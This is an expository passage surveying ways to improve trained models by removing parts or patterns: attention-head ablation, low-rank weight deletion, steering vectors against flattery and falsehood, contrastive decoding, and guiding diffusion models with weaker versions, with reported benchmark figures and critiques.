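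Filtering can at most leave only the best recorded behaviour, and a clone of that behaviour still makes imitation errors. The clone can surpass its best source only if the remaining data contains random slips that sampling at a low temperature can remove, or good stretches from different sources. Even matching the selected episodes can be difficult. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), a model trained on filtered recordings moved only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all of them and succeeded no more often.

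Removing moments from within an episode can help more, at least with speed. A robot that copies people normally moves at their pace, but deleting some recorded frames teaches it to cover the same path in fewer steps. *VOLT* (2026) speeds up only selected stretches, because speeding up everything causes more failures where the robot has to be precise. In *RePace* (2026), training on accelerated recordings cut the time for successful attempts by 36.4%, but the success rate fell from 97.45% to 92.45%, with the largest drop on the longest tasks.

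## Switching off parts of a trained network

Besides filtering the recordings a model learns from, researchers can look for parts of a trained model that do more harm than good. In most earlier work on ablation, researchers looked for heads that the model could do without or that a skill depended on. Finding a head whose removal improves the model is more surprising, because training adjusted that head to reduce the model's errors.

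### Removing up to three heads

Nguyen and colleagues searched for such heads in SmolLM3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with about 3 billion weights. They used four tasks: arithmetic; BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage; and MBPP, in which it writes short programs.

The researchers first switched off one head at a time and scored the model on a discovery set of 2,000 examples (374 for programming). They took the ten heads whose removal helped most and tried all 165 pairs and trios of them, for a total of 741 edits in a model with 576 heads. Finally, they chose the best edit and tested it on 500 to 10,042 held-out examples per task. The table shows accuracy on the held-out examples before and after the edit.

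| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4% → 83.5% | 89.5% → 90.9% | 68.0% → 74.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 82.6% → 84.9% | 80.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 81.3% |
| Plausible continuations | 75.8% → 77.1% | 75.0% → 76.7% | 71.6% → 73.8% |
| Short programs | 50.4% → 52.0% | 60.4% → 62.2% | 47.8% → 53.0% |

All 12 scores rose, but some of the gains come from few examples. SmolLM3 solved 8 more of the 500 programming problems, which could be luck if the edit changed the outcome on more than about 17 of them. Its gain on plausible continuations looks smaller but is much less likely to be luck. It got about 130 more questions right, which could reasonably be luck only if the edit changed the outcome on more than 4,000.

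In arithmetic, switching off parts helped less when the intact model was already good. Qwen2.5 started at 89.5% accuracy and made 13% fewer errors, while Llama 3.2 made 20% fewer and SmolLM3 made 44% fewer. On each of the other three tasks, the weakest model gained the most, but it was always Llama 3.2, so the cause could be something else about that model. Across all 12 results, the correlation between starting accuracy and gain is only about −0.19. The results are consistent with better models having less to gain, but three models are too few to establish it.

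The large arithmetic gain may also have a mundane explanation. SmolLM3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, but the researchers turned this mode off. Writing out its reasoning might have corrected many of the same errors without any edit to the network.

### How training can produce a harmful head

Nguyen and colleagues also proved that ordinary training can create a head like this in a very small attention model with three heads and two tasks. Each input contains three numbers. The first is always 1 or −1. The second is 1 or −1 on task A and 0 on task B, while the third is 0 on task A and 1 or −1 on task B. On task A, the right answer is *b* times the second number, so the first number is irrelevant. On task B, the right answer is *a* times the first number plus *c* times the third.

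The model can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. Task A needs a weight of 0 on the first number, and task B needs a weight of *a*. If both tasks are equally common, the best compromise is *a*/2. With *a* = 2, the weight is 1 and the average squared error is 1 on each task.

Only the total weight on each number affects the answers, so the three heads could share it in any proportions. But according to the theorem, almost all of the weight on each number ends up in a single head if training starts from small enough random values. A head's contribution is roughly the product of four trained values, and each value grows at a rate that depends on the product of the other three. Growth is therefore very slow at first and then accelerates. The head with the best starting values accelerates first and removes the error that drives learning before the other heads have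 grown.

Each head is equally likely to win each number, so the chance that the head that wins the conflicting number wins neither of the other two is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. When that happens, switching the head off sets the weight on the first number to almost zero. With *a* = 2, the error on task A falls from 1 to 0 and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4, so the total doubles from 2 to 4.

In this small model, removing the head makes the model a specialist. It can't improve the model overall, because training had already found the weights with the lowest total error. Real language models leave more room for improvement, since they are trained to predict text, not to score well on a benchmark. But Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that task conflict explains their results in the three language models. Their main results also give each edit's effect only on the task used to choose it, so they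 don't show whether the arithmetic edit made SmolLM3 worse at anything else.

A system could keep both benefits by switching the head off for task A and on for task B. The errors would then be 0 and 1, a lower total than any fixed setting allows. This requires recognising the task, which a more capable network could do for itself. The third number is always 0 on task A and never 0 on task B, so a network that could use this difference would have no conflict to resolve. This is one reason to expect smaller gains from removing heads in larger models.

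Earlier studies found the same kind of conflict in particular settings. According to Nguyen and colleagues, William Held and Diyi Yang showed in 2023 that removing heads involved in interference between languages can improve a multilingual model's performance in a chosen language. In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues improved question answering by removing heads that matter when a model's stored knowledge contradicts the text it is given.

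### Deleting the weak components of a weight matrix

Heads are not the only removable parts. Transformers also contain *feed-forward layers*, which process each position in the text separately, and each of these layers multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. Any such matrix W can be written as a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component measures how much of the direction v is present in the input and adds a proportional amount of the direction u to the output. The number σ sets the component's strength, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) improved language models by deleting the weak components of a single matrix, a method they called LASER. The best setting often deleted more than 80% of the components.

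For each model and task, 20% of the examples were used to choose which matrix to edit and how much of it to delete, and the other 80% were used to test the edit. The accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, rose from 13.1% to 24.0% on a set of facts from Wikipedia. Across three models and eight tasks, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.1 points in the other. A game-playing transformer solved 53% of its box-pushing puzzles, up from 50.7%.

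GPT-J mostly recovered facts that appeared less often in its training text. Before the edit, it had often answered questions about them with a common word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues ran the matrix with only its weak components, the model gave common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the strong and weak components held conflicting answers, and that combining them produced a common word.

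Answering "the" is not always a mistake, however. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, prompted another model, Pythia-1B, with "Madrid is located in". The intact model continued with "the north of Spain", and after LASER it continued with "Spain". LASER cut the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30. A test that scores only the next word marks the first continuation wrong, though the model clearly connected Madrid with Spain. Adding "the country of" to the prompt also made the unedited model answer "Spain".

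Better prompts can also replace the edit on harder questions. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math problems, and prompts usually include eight worked examples before each question. With one example, LASER raised the Phi-3 model's score from 56.0% to 66.1%, but with eight it lowered the score slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%. Two versions of Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, with small gains after one or two examples and losses of 2 to 3 points after eight. The edited models never matched the intact models' best scores.

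### Correcting an error that most of the data contains

Chen and colleagues also trained a small transformer on artificial sequences to find out why LASER can work. Each sequence had its own right answer, which the model could find by looking back at what followed earlier appearances of a trigger symbol. But half of the time, a fixed noise symbol followed the trigger instead.

The trained model predicted noise about half the time, as a perfect imitator would. Removing its second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the right answer to about 0.98. That layer had learned the simple rule that noise follows the trigger. The attention heads had learned to look back for the right answer and ignore the noise.

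This goes further than lowering the temperature, which would only amplify the noise if the noise followed the trigger more than half of the time. Chen and colleagues report similar results at other noise levels. Removal can therefore correct even a shared error, as long as the network stores the error and the right answer in different places. But nothing in the training data marks the noise as wrong, so the researchers had to make that judgment themselves. The error was also simple, a single symbol that never varied. A bias that runs through thousands of differently worded opinions may not be confined to one layer.

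### Heads that copy mistakes from the prompt

A language model can also pick up mistakes from its prompt. Given several solved examples before a question, it tends to continue their pattern, including any errors. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave GPT-J examples in which every label was wrong in a consistent way, such as positive reviews labelled negative. Over 14 sets of classification questions, GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5% after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones.

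The model's intermediate layers gave better answers than its final layer. Cutting out everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after wrong examples to 47.7% and lowered accuracy after correct examples by only 1.5 points. Switching off only the attention heads in the later layers had almost the same effect, while switching off only the feed-forward layers there had very little effect.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same kind. They picked the top five using an artificial exercise in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. Switching off those five heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between correct and wrong examples by 39% on average across the 14 real datasets. Switching off five random heads had little effect. The researchers chose the heads using a different task, so the result is less likely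 to come from tuning to a benchmark.

The improvement was uneven. When only half of the labels were wrong, the gap narrowed by 15% on average, but it widened on some datasets. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports two further groups of heads that help a model process false examples.

These heads copy the pattern in the prompt, which is right when a user deliberately introduces a new convention. For example, a company might want its reviews labelled "negative" whenever they mention a competitor. Switching the heads off makes the model rely more on its training and less on the user, which helps only if the user is mistaken.

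### Choosing a path with the answer in hand

The largest gains come from experiments that choose a new path through the network for each question by skipping or repeating whole layers. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for such paths in six models. Skipping alone raised average accuracy on a set of easy science questions from about 45% to 85%. When repetition was also allowed, all six models reached exactly 95.8%, including one that started at 24.8%.

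Those figures are upper bounds because the search used the correct answer to each question. It gave a path a reward of 1 if the path produced that answer, and kept the paths that succeeded. *Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the method impractical, since nobody has the answers when a model is in use. It also reports that the search made 200 attempts per question. On a question with four options, 11 random guesses would include the right answer 95.8% of the time.

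The results on harder questions fit this explanation. On the hardest of five levels of math problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, skipping layers raised average accuracy only from about 5% to 9%. Li and colleagues suggest instead that easy questions need fewer layers. Both explanations may be partly right, but a search that has access to the answers can't distinguish between them.

Methods that choose a path without seeing the answer improve accuracy far less. Heakl and colleagues trained small add-on networks to decide whether to skip, run or repeat each layer. Accuracy rose by 2.25 points on the kinds of questions used in training and fell by 0.85 points on other benchmarks. In a follow-up also called *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared the two approaches on mathematics problems with a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Searching with access to the answers raised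 average accuracy from 28% to 68%, while a network that predicted a path from the question alone raised it from 33% to 35% on a different set of test problems.

That network could also produce five paths for each question. At least one of the five gave the right answer 51% of the time, compared with 44% for five ordinary samples from the intact model. The chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct is called *pass@k*. A user would still have to recognise the right answer among the five.

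In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) checked how many successful paths were flukes. They reordered the answer options in visual puzzles converted to text and ran the paths again. Two-thirds of the paths the search had counted as successful then failed.

They also ran a fair test, choosing paths from ten solved examples in each of 49 exam subjects and testing them on other questions. The chosen path was more accurate than the intact model for two of the seven models and less accurate for the other five, by up to 13 points. Using the chosen path only when the model was clearly more confident in that path's answer raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average. For most of the models, a change of almost half a point in either direction would hardly matter, but the weakest, which had scored 24.2%, gained 6.7 points. On the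 puzzles, choosing a path from each puzzle's own examples raised the same model's score from 27% to 43%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Štefánik and colleagues found that nearly all of these helpful paths ran a short block of layers one extra time, which gives the model more computation rather than removing anything. In the mathematics search by Li and colleagues, the same Llama model gained 6 points from skipping alone and 15 from repetition alone, even with the answers available, and only the gain from skipping counts as subtractive.

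### When removal destroys ability

Removing larger parts of a network usually does great damage. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two small models that combine ordinary attention with a way of processing sequences that needs less computation, in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. In each test, they removed all the components of one type. The table shows scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%.

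| Model and edit | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, intact | 35% | 48.9% |
| Attention layers removed | 0% | 21.4% |
| Cheaper layers removed | 0% | 25.0% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, intact | 40% | 56.8% |
| Attention removed | 0% | 22.8% |
| Cheaper component removed | 3% | 22.4% |

The mathematics scores come from only 100 problems, but the collapse is far too large to be due to chance. It doesn't contradict the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who switched off at most three heads out of several hundred, whereas the smallest removal in the table took out 6 of 24 whole layers. Removing the same number of layers at random lowered average accuracy by about as much, so we can learn little from the damage about whether one type of component is especially important.

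Even milder removals hurt mathematical performance. When Borobia and colleagues removed attention from only the last third of Falcon-H1, its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 56.8% to 55.3%, but its GSM8K score fell from 40% to 26%. Errors accumulate over a long calculation, so testing an edit only on short questions may miss the harm it does on longer ones.

A part can also look redundant without being harmful. ShortGPT, a method for making models smaller, deletes the layers that change their input least. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it cut the 3-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy on the easiest mathematics problems from 51% to 16%. Removals that help are exceptions, which researchers found by testing hundreds of candidates against labelled examples.

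### Which level the gains reach

These studies all compare an edited model with its unedited version, not with the people who wrote its training text. Judging by their scores, the edited models seem to remain well below their best sources. GPT-J still missed 76% of the Wikipedia facts after LASER, although its training text included Wikipedia. SmolLM3 still got one arithmetic problem in six wrong, and a careful person with a pencil would do better. Some edited models may outperform their average source on some tasks, but confirming this would require a direct test.

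The artificial sequences are the exception, because there removal raised the model above its only source. The data gave the right answer half the time, and the edited model gave it 98% of the time. The model did not exceed what all sources combined could show, since anyone who compared the symbols after each trigger and knew which one was noise could have found the same answer. A language model could do the same only if it already held a better answer than its best source gives and stored it separately from the error that hides it. The answers must already be in the model because the choice of three heads carries too little information to supply them.

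Combining many edits might improve a model further, much as a model that has learned from a cardiologist and a dermatologist can outscore both, but it is hard to know which edit to use. Štefánik and colleagues had seven models answer exam questions in three ways: directly, with an altered path, or after written reasoning. Written reasoning alone scored 69.2% on average, and picking the best of the three with hindsight would have scored 81.6%. Their best rule for choosing by the model's own confidence scored 71.2%, which is about a sixth of the possible gain. Some of the remaining gain was probably due to luck, which no rule could predict.

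## Subtracting directions and weaker models' predictions

Switching off an attention head removes everything that head does, useful or not. Researchers can also leave the whole network running and remove a single pattern from its activations. Or they can run a weaker model alongside the one they want to improve and subtract the weaker model's predictions, on the assumption that outputs to which both models give the same probability are more often mistakes.

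### Finding a direction and removing it

To find a steering vector for flattery, researchers collect some answers in which a model flatters the user and some in which it doesn't, then record the activations at one layer for both groups. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, give the usual formula, which takes the difference between the two averages:

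v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The labels that sort the answers into groups are the selection information. If h is the activation for a new input, there are two common ways to suppress the trait:

- Subtraction: h′ = h − αv, where α sets the strength.
- Projection: h′ = h − (h · u)u, where u is v rescaled to length 1 and h · u is the amount of h that lies along it.

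Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difference. Suppose the average activation is (5, 6) when the model flatters and (2, 2) when it is frank. Then v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and u is (0.6, 0.8). A new input with activation (5, 5) has 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 units of flattery, compared with 2.8 for the average frank answer. Subtracting v once gives (2, 1), which has 2 units. Projection gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has 0 units.

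Subtraction moves every input by the same amount, whether or not it needs correcting. An activation of (2, 2), which was already frank, becomes (−1, −2), with −2.2 units of flattery, and the model may become needlessly harsh. Projection avoids this overshoot by bringing every input to the same level along the flattery direction, but it also erases any other information stored along that direction. If part of the apparent flattery is the model's representation of the user's work as good, projection removes that too.

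A fixed steering vector makes the same change every time, so it cannot hold a separate answer for each question. But a vector of 512 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 8,192 bits, compared with 26 for choosing three heads. A small steering edit is therefore weaker evidence than a choice of heads that the ability was already in the model.

### Truthfulness

An early test, now mainly of historical interest, targeted popular misconceptions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what shape scholars once thought the Earth was, that some people get wrong because of false beliefs. Many of these mistakes are shared errors.

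The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while the model answered truthfully only about a third of the time. That gap overstates how much correct information the model held but left out of its answers, because random guessing gets half of true-or-false judgments right but rarely produces a right answer from scratch. The researchers then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the best probes from the average for false answers towards the average for true ones.

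They also did this for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They found the directions using half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. When the models only had to rank a true answer above several false ones, the gains were only 4.1 and 5.6 percentage points.

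Some of Vicuna's gain came from more cautious answers, since "I have no comment" counts as true. Its scores imply that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Alpaca's share barely changed, so caution can't explain its improvement.

The vector couldn't have supplied answers to questions it had never been fitted to, so the models must already have contained much of the knowledge. A comparison with prompting suggests that the vector worked mostly by steering the models toward a certain kind of answer, rather than by removing an obstacle to using that knowledge. Using labelled examples from 5% of the questions, the vector raised the original LLaMA-7B from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting worked examples from the same share of questions in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and doing both raised it to 51.4%. The effects of the two methods overlap heavily, as they would if both acted as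 an instruction to answer literally rather than repeat what people usually say.

The vector also made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting ordinary web text. The model's average loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, so the typical probability it gave to the next token fell by about 27%. Yet its scores on three other knowledge tests rose slightly, for example from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. A model can get worse at predicting text without giving worse answers, because much of what people write is wrong.

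### Chess skill

Chess allows a cleaner test, because a model that predicts moves has to account for the players' skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on the text of 16 million Lichess games. A probe on the larger model classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, subtracted the weak average from the strong one, and added the resulting skill vector to the models' activations while they played.

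The opponent was the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Each score comes from 5,000 games and counts a draw as half a win. Some games began from the usual starting position and others after 20 random moves.

| Model and start | No vector | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, usual start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, usual start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
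| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The larger model gained only about 23 rating points from the usual start, and the true gain may be smaller because Karvonen reports the best of several settings. It gained about 230 points from a random start.

The likely reason is that 20 random moves look like terrible play. Another probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, and a model that imitates weak players well will keep playing badly. The skill vector corrects this low estimate of skill, which was making the model play worse. There was little to correct in a normal game, because the training games had an average rating of 1690, well above the model's own level, so the moves it was trained to predict were already better than those it could find.

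The vector depended on players' ratings for selection, and it didn't make the model better than the players in its training data. The model scored 72.3% against a 1300-rated opponent, which corresponds to a rating of about 1470, below the average for players in the data.

### How much could suppression release?

Developers would particularly like to suppress traits that stop a model from giving an answer it already has. If a user writes that 347 × 28 is surely 9,616, a flattering model may agree even though it would have found 9,716 on its own. Anthropic introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 to target such traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method takes a plain-language description of a trait and automatically finds a direction for it, using the same difference of averages. Subtracting the direction suppresses the trait, even when later training introduced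 it by accident.

This kind of subtraction can damage other abilities. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a steering vector makes the same change to every piece of text and affects every part of the network that reads from the altered activations, while the trait may depend on only a few attention heads. Stronger subtraction disturbs everything else more. Suppressing flattery can improve accuracy only on questions that the model could answer correctly but got wrong because it flattered the user.

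In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often models encode right answers but don't give them, whatever the reason. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 obscure facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether an answer was right. The table shows average accuracy under different ways of choosing an answer.

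| Answer chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 13.3% |
| The model's answer at temperature zero | 21.2% |
| The most common sample | 22.0% |
| The sample the probe scored highest | 23.7% |
| The probe's choice after adding any missing right answer | 32.0% |
| A right answer whenever one was sampled | 44.3% |

Lowering the temperature provided the largest practical gain, about 8 points. Keeping only the sample that the probe ranked highest added another 2.5 points. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one but could not select it because none of the 1,000 samples contained it.

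A suppression method that brought out everything the probe could recognise would raise accuracy on facts like these from 21% to about 32%. That is a large gain, but the models would still get about two-thirds of the questions wrong. The estimate is rough, because a better probe might find more hidden knowledge, and this one may sometimes have picked the added answer because it was worded differently from the samples. The 44.3% figure is a poor measure of knowledge, since 1,000 attempts will include some lucky guesses.

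Deleting wrong answers from the output would not be enough to reach 32%. When asked who made the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It gave "Volvo" 0.012 and the full answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability near zero. Removing "BMW" would raise "Volvo" only to about 0.05. The probe still scored "Volvo Buses" highest. A successful edit would therefore have to act inside the network, on whatever keeps that information from reaching the output.

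### Does steering unlock reasoning or teach it?

The dispute over hidden abilities is sharpest for *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers make them from ordinary *base models*, mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, or by *distillation*, which trains the model to imitate solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. Reasoning models check their work and *backtrack*, abandoning one approach to try another, much more often than ordinary models do.

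In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce reasoning models by steering their base models. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards what the reasoning model would write. The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to apply. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems.

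| Base model | Reasoning model's training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. It closed about 8% for the four distilled models, or 11% if the average includes a model trained both ways. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The 76% average includes a weaker result on harder problems, where steering closed only 49–60% of the gap for the two larger models.

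They also argue that so few vectors, applied to only 5–12% of the text, carry too little information to dictate the answers, but the vectors can carry far more than an answer requires. If one fragment in ten receives one of 15 vectors, the pattern can carry about 0.86 bits per fragment, or 430 bits over a solution of 500 fragments, while a three-digit answer takes about 10 bits. The vectors are unlikely to encode the answers, but the two models often disagree where the base model is about to go wrong, so their disagreements provide valuable information from a stronger model about where to intervene.

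The control experiments support this concern. With the full method, steering closed about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks for both the 1.5-billion and the 32-billion-weight model. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one worse than its unsteered base. Random vectors at the right positions made both models worse, so the content of the vectors matters too. The base models could carry out the steps, but a trained model was needed to determine when, so steering in this experiment supplied a learned instruction throughout the solution.

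In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the written solutions of a reasoning model distilled from it and recorded Llama's activations shortly before each backtrack. The resulting vector made the reasoning model backtrack much more often. It had no such effect on the base model, and neither did a vector taken from the reasoning model. The base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, but only the reasoning training connected that representation to the behaviour.

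This doesn't contradict the results of Venhoff and colleagues, because the same pair of models appears in the last row of their table, where steering gained almost nothing. It's unclear why distilled models are so hard to reproduce. Training may have given them new skills, or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the search for vectors may have missed skills that were already there. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair and measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait", which also became more frequent when they added random noise. They didn't test whether the extra backtracking led to better answers.

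Sometimes the learned instruction is very simple. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze every weight in a model and used reinforcement learning to train only a vector added to its activations. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training on six mathematics benchmarks. The vector mainly made the model begin its solution with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unedited model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

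Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, which is far too little information to teach a model mathematics, so the ability behind those 10 points was already in the model. The vector improved how the model began its answers. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the favoured word was "Step".

Part of the remaining gain from using vectors at every layer seems to come from making the model's choices less random, which lowering the temperature also does. When the models sampled at temperature 1, no vector at a single layer matched the full set, but at temperature zero several did.

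Vectors trained on one model don't always help a similar one. Vectors trained on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model improved its instruction-following version 94% as much as vectors trained on that version did. But vectors trained on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made the corresponding instruction-following model worse.

### Subtracting a weaker model's predictions

*Contrastive decoding* needs no labelled examples of a trait. It compares the probabilities that a stronger and a weaker model give to each possible next fragment, and favours those that the stronger model finds much likelier. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, score each fragment as

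(1 + β) × log p(strong) − β × log p(weak)

where β sets the strength of the subtraction. This is the same as multiplying the stronger model's probability by (p(strong)/p(weak))^β and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is the square root of the ratio. Treating whole answers as single fragments, the multiplication example might look like this:

| Answer to 347 × 28 | Stronger model | Weaker model | After subtraction |
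|---|---|---|---|
| 9,716 (right) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 9,616 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 9,706 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

The stronger model's most likely answer is wrong. Subtracting the weaker model's predictions corrects it because the weaker model gives that wrong answer just as often but gives the right answer much less often. Contrastive decoding can therefore remove even an error that most sources share, provided that the right answer is more likely, relative to the error, in the stronger model than in the weaker one.

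The ratio alone is a poor guide because it can favor unlikely fragments. A fragment with a probability of 0.01 in the stronger model and 0.000001 in the weaker one would have its probability multiplied by 100, putting it ahead of everything in the table. O'Brien and Lewis therefore exclude any fragment whose probability in the stronger model is less than a tenth of the highest.

They tested the method on the LLaMA models of 2023, using one with 1.5 billion weights as the weaker model. On GSM8K, the largest model's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 56.8%, and three smaller models gained 4 to 8 points. When the largest model solved each problem 20 times and gave its most common answer, subtraction raised its accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%. Voting had already cancelled much of the random error, so subtraction must have corrected some mistakes that the model made repeatedly. These may include copying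 phrases from the question instead of reasoning about it, which became less common with subtraction.

But the predictions two models share are often correct. Subtraction lowered the largest model's score on trivia questions from 72.2% to 69.9%, and slightly hurt it on plain arithmetic, despite the example above. It made almost no difference on MATH, a harder benchmark where the model solved only about one problem in ten. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that subtraction can't help with problems far beyond the stronger model, because there is little difference between the two models to amplify.

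Accuracy also depends on the choice of weaker model and on β, the strength of the subtraction. Using a weaker model with 7 billion weights reduced accuracy, probably because it shared too many of the stronger model's abilities. Doubling β to 1 cut the largest model's GSM8K score to 44.6%, below its score without subtraction. *LightReasoner* (2025) also lists the need for a large gap in ability as a limitation of this method. It instead uses the difference between the two models' predictions to train the stronger model.

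Newer methods create the weaker model by weakening the stronger one. *PruneCD* (2025) removes some of its layers. The weakened model must still be good enough to make plausible mistakes, because subtracting nearly uniform probabilities changes almost nothing. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network intact but blanks out the parts of its earlier reasoning that it was most confident about. The method subtracts the resulting predictions only where the original model is unsure of its next step.

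This raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights by about 3–5% on recent mathematics competitions. The gain is modest. AIME, one of the competitions, has 30 problems a year, so 3% is about one problem. Tang, Gao and colleagues also used AIME to choose their confidence thresholds, so the results on the other competitions are better evidence.

### Guiding an image model with a worse version of itself

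The same idea works for images. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and turns it into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, run a smaller or less-trained version of the model at the same time and exaggerate the difference between their predictions:

guided prediction = good + (w − 1) × (good − bad)

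If the good model predicts a brightness of 0.6 for some pixel and the bad one predicts 0.5, setting w to 2 gives 0.7.

Karras and colleagues explain why this helps. Training heavily penalises a model for giving any real picture a near-zero probability. A model with limited capacity therefore spreads its probability too widely, and some of the pictures it produces are strange or broken. The worse version has the same fault to a greater degree, so the difference between them points back towards realistic pictures. Making the model favour likelier pictures, as a low temperature would, also removes the broken ones, but it reduces variety and detail.

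A test in which Karras and colleagues deliberately damaged a model supports this explanation. They measured quality with FID, which compares a large set of generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. The intact model scored 2.56. Randomly switching off 5% of its units worsened the score to 4.98, and switching off 10% worsened it to 15.00. Guiding the first damaged version with the second gave 2.55, as good as the intact model, because comparing the two revealed the direction of the damage.

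This works only if the two versions have the same kind of fault. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) gets both versions from a single network by running it once normally and once with random units switched off.

With undamaged models, guidance achieved what were then record FIDs of 1.25 for large pictures and 1.01 for small ones. FID measures how closely a model's pictures match its training data, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that they were better than that data. Guidance removes errors that the model added.

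### More selective edits

Sun and colleagues try to avoid the side effects of steering by using the vector to decide which parts of the network to change. For each attention head and each unit in the feed-forward layers, they measure how closely its average output aligns with the vector, from −1 to 1. They leave parts with an alignment near zero unchanged. They permanently change the weights of the rest, strengthening parts that point towards the desired trait and weakening those that point away from it. With a cutoff of 0.1, for example, a head at 0.05 would stay the same, while a head at −0.3 would be weakened twice as much as one at −0.2, because it is twice as far past the cutoff.

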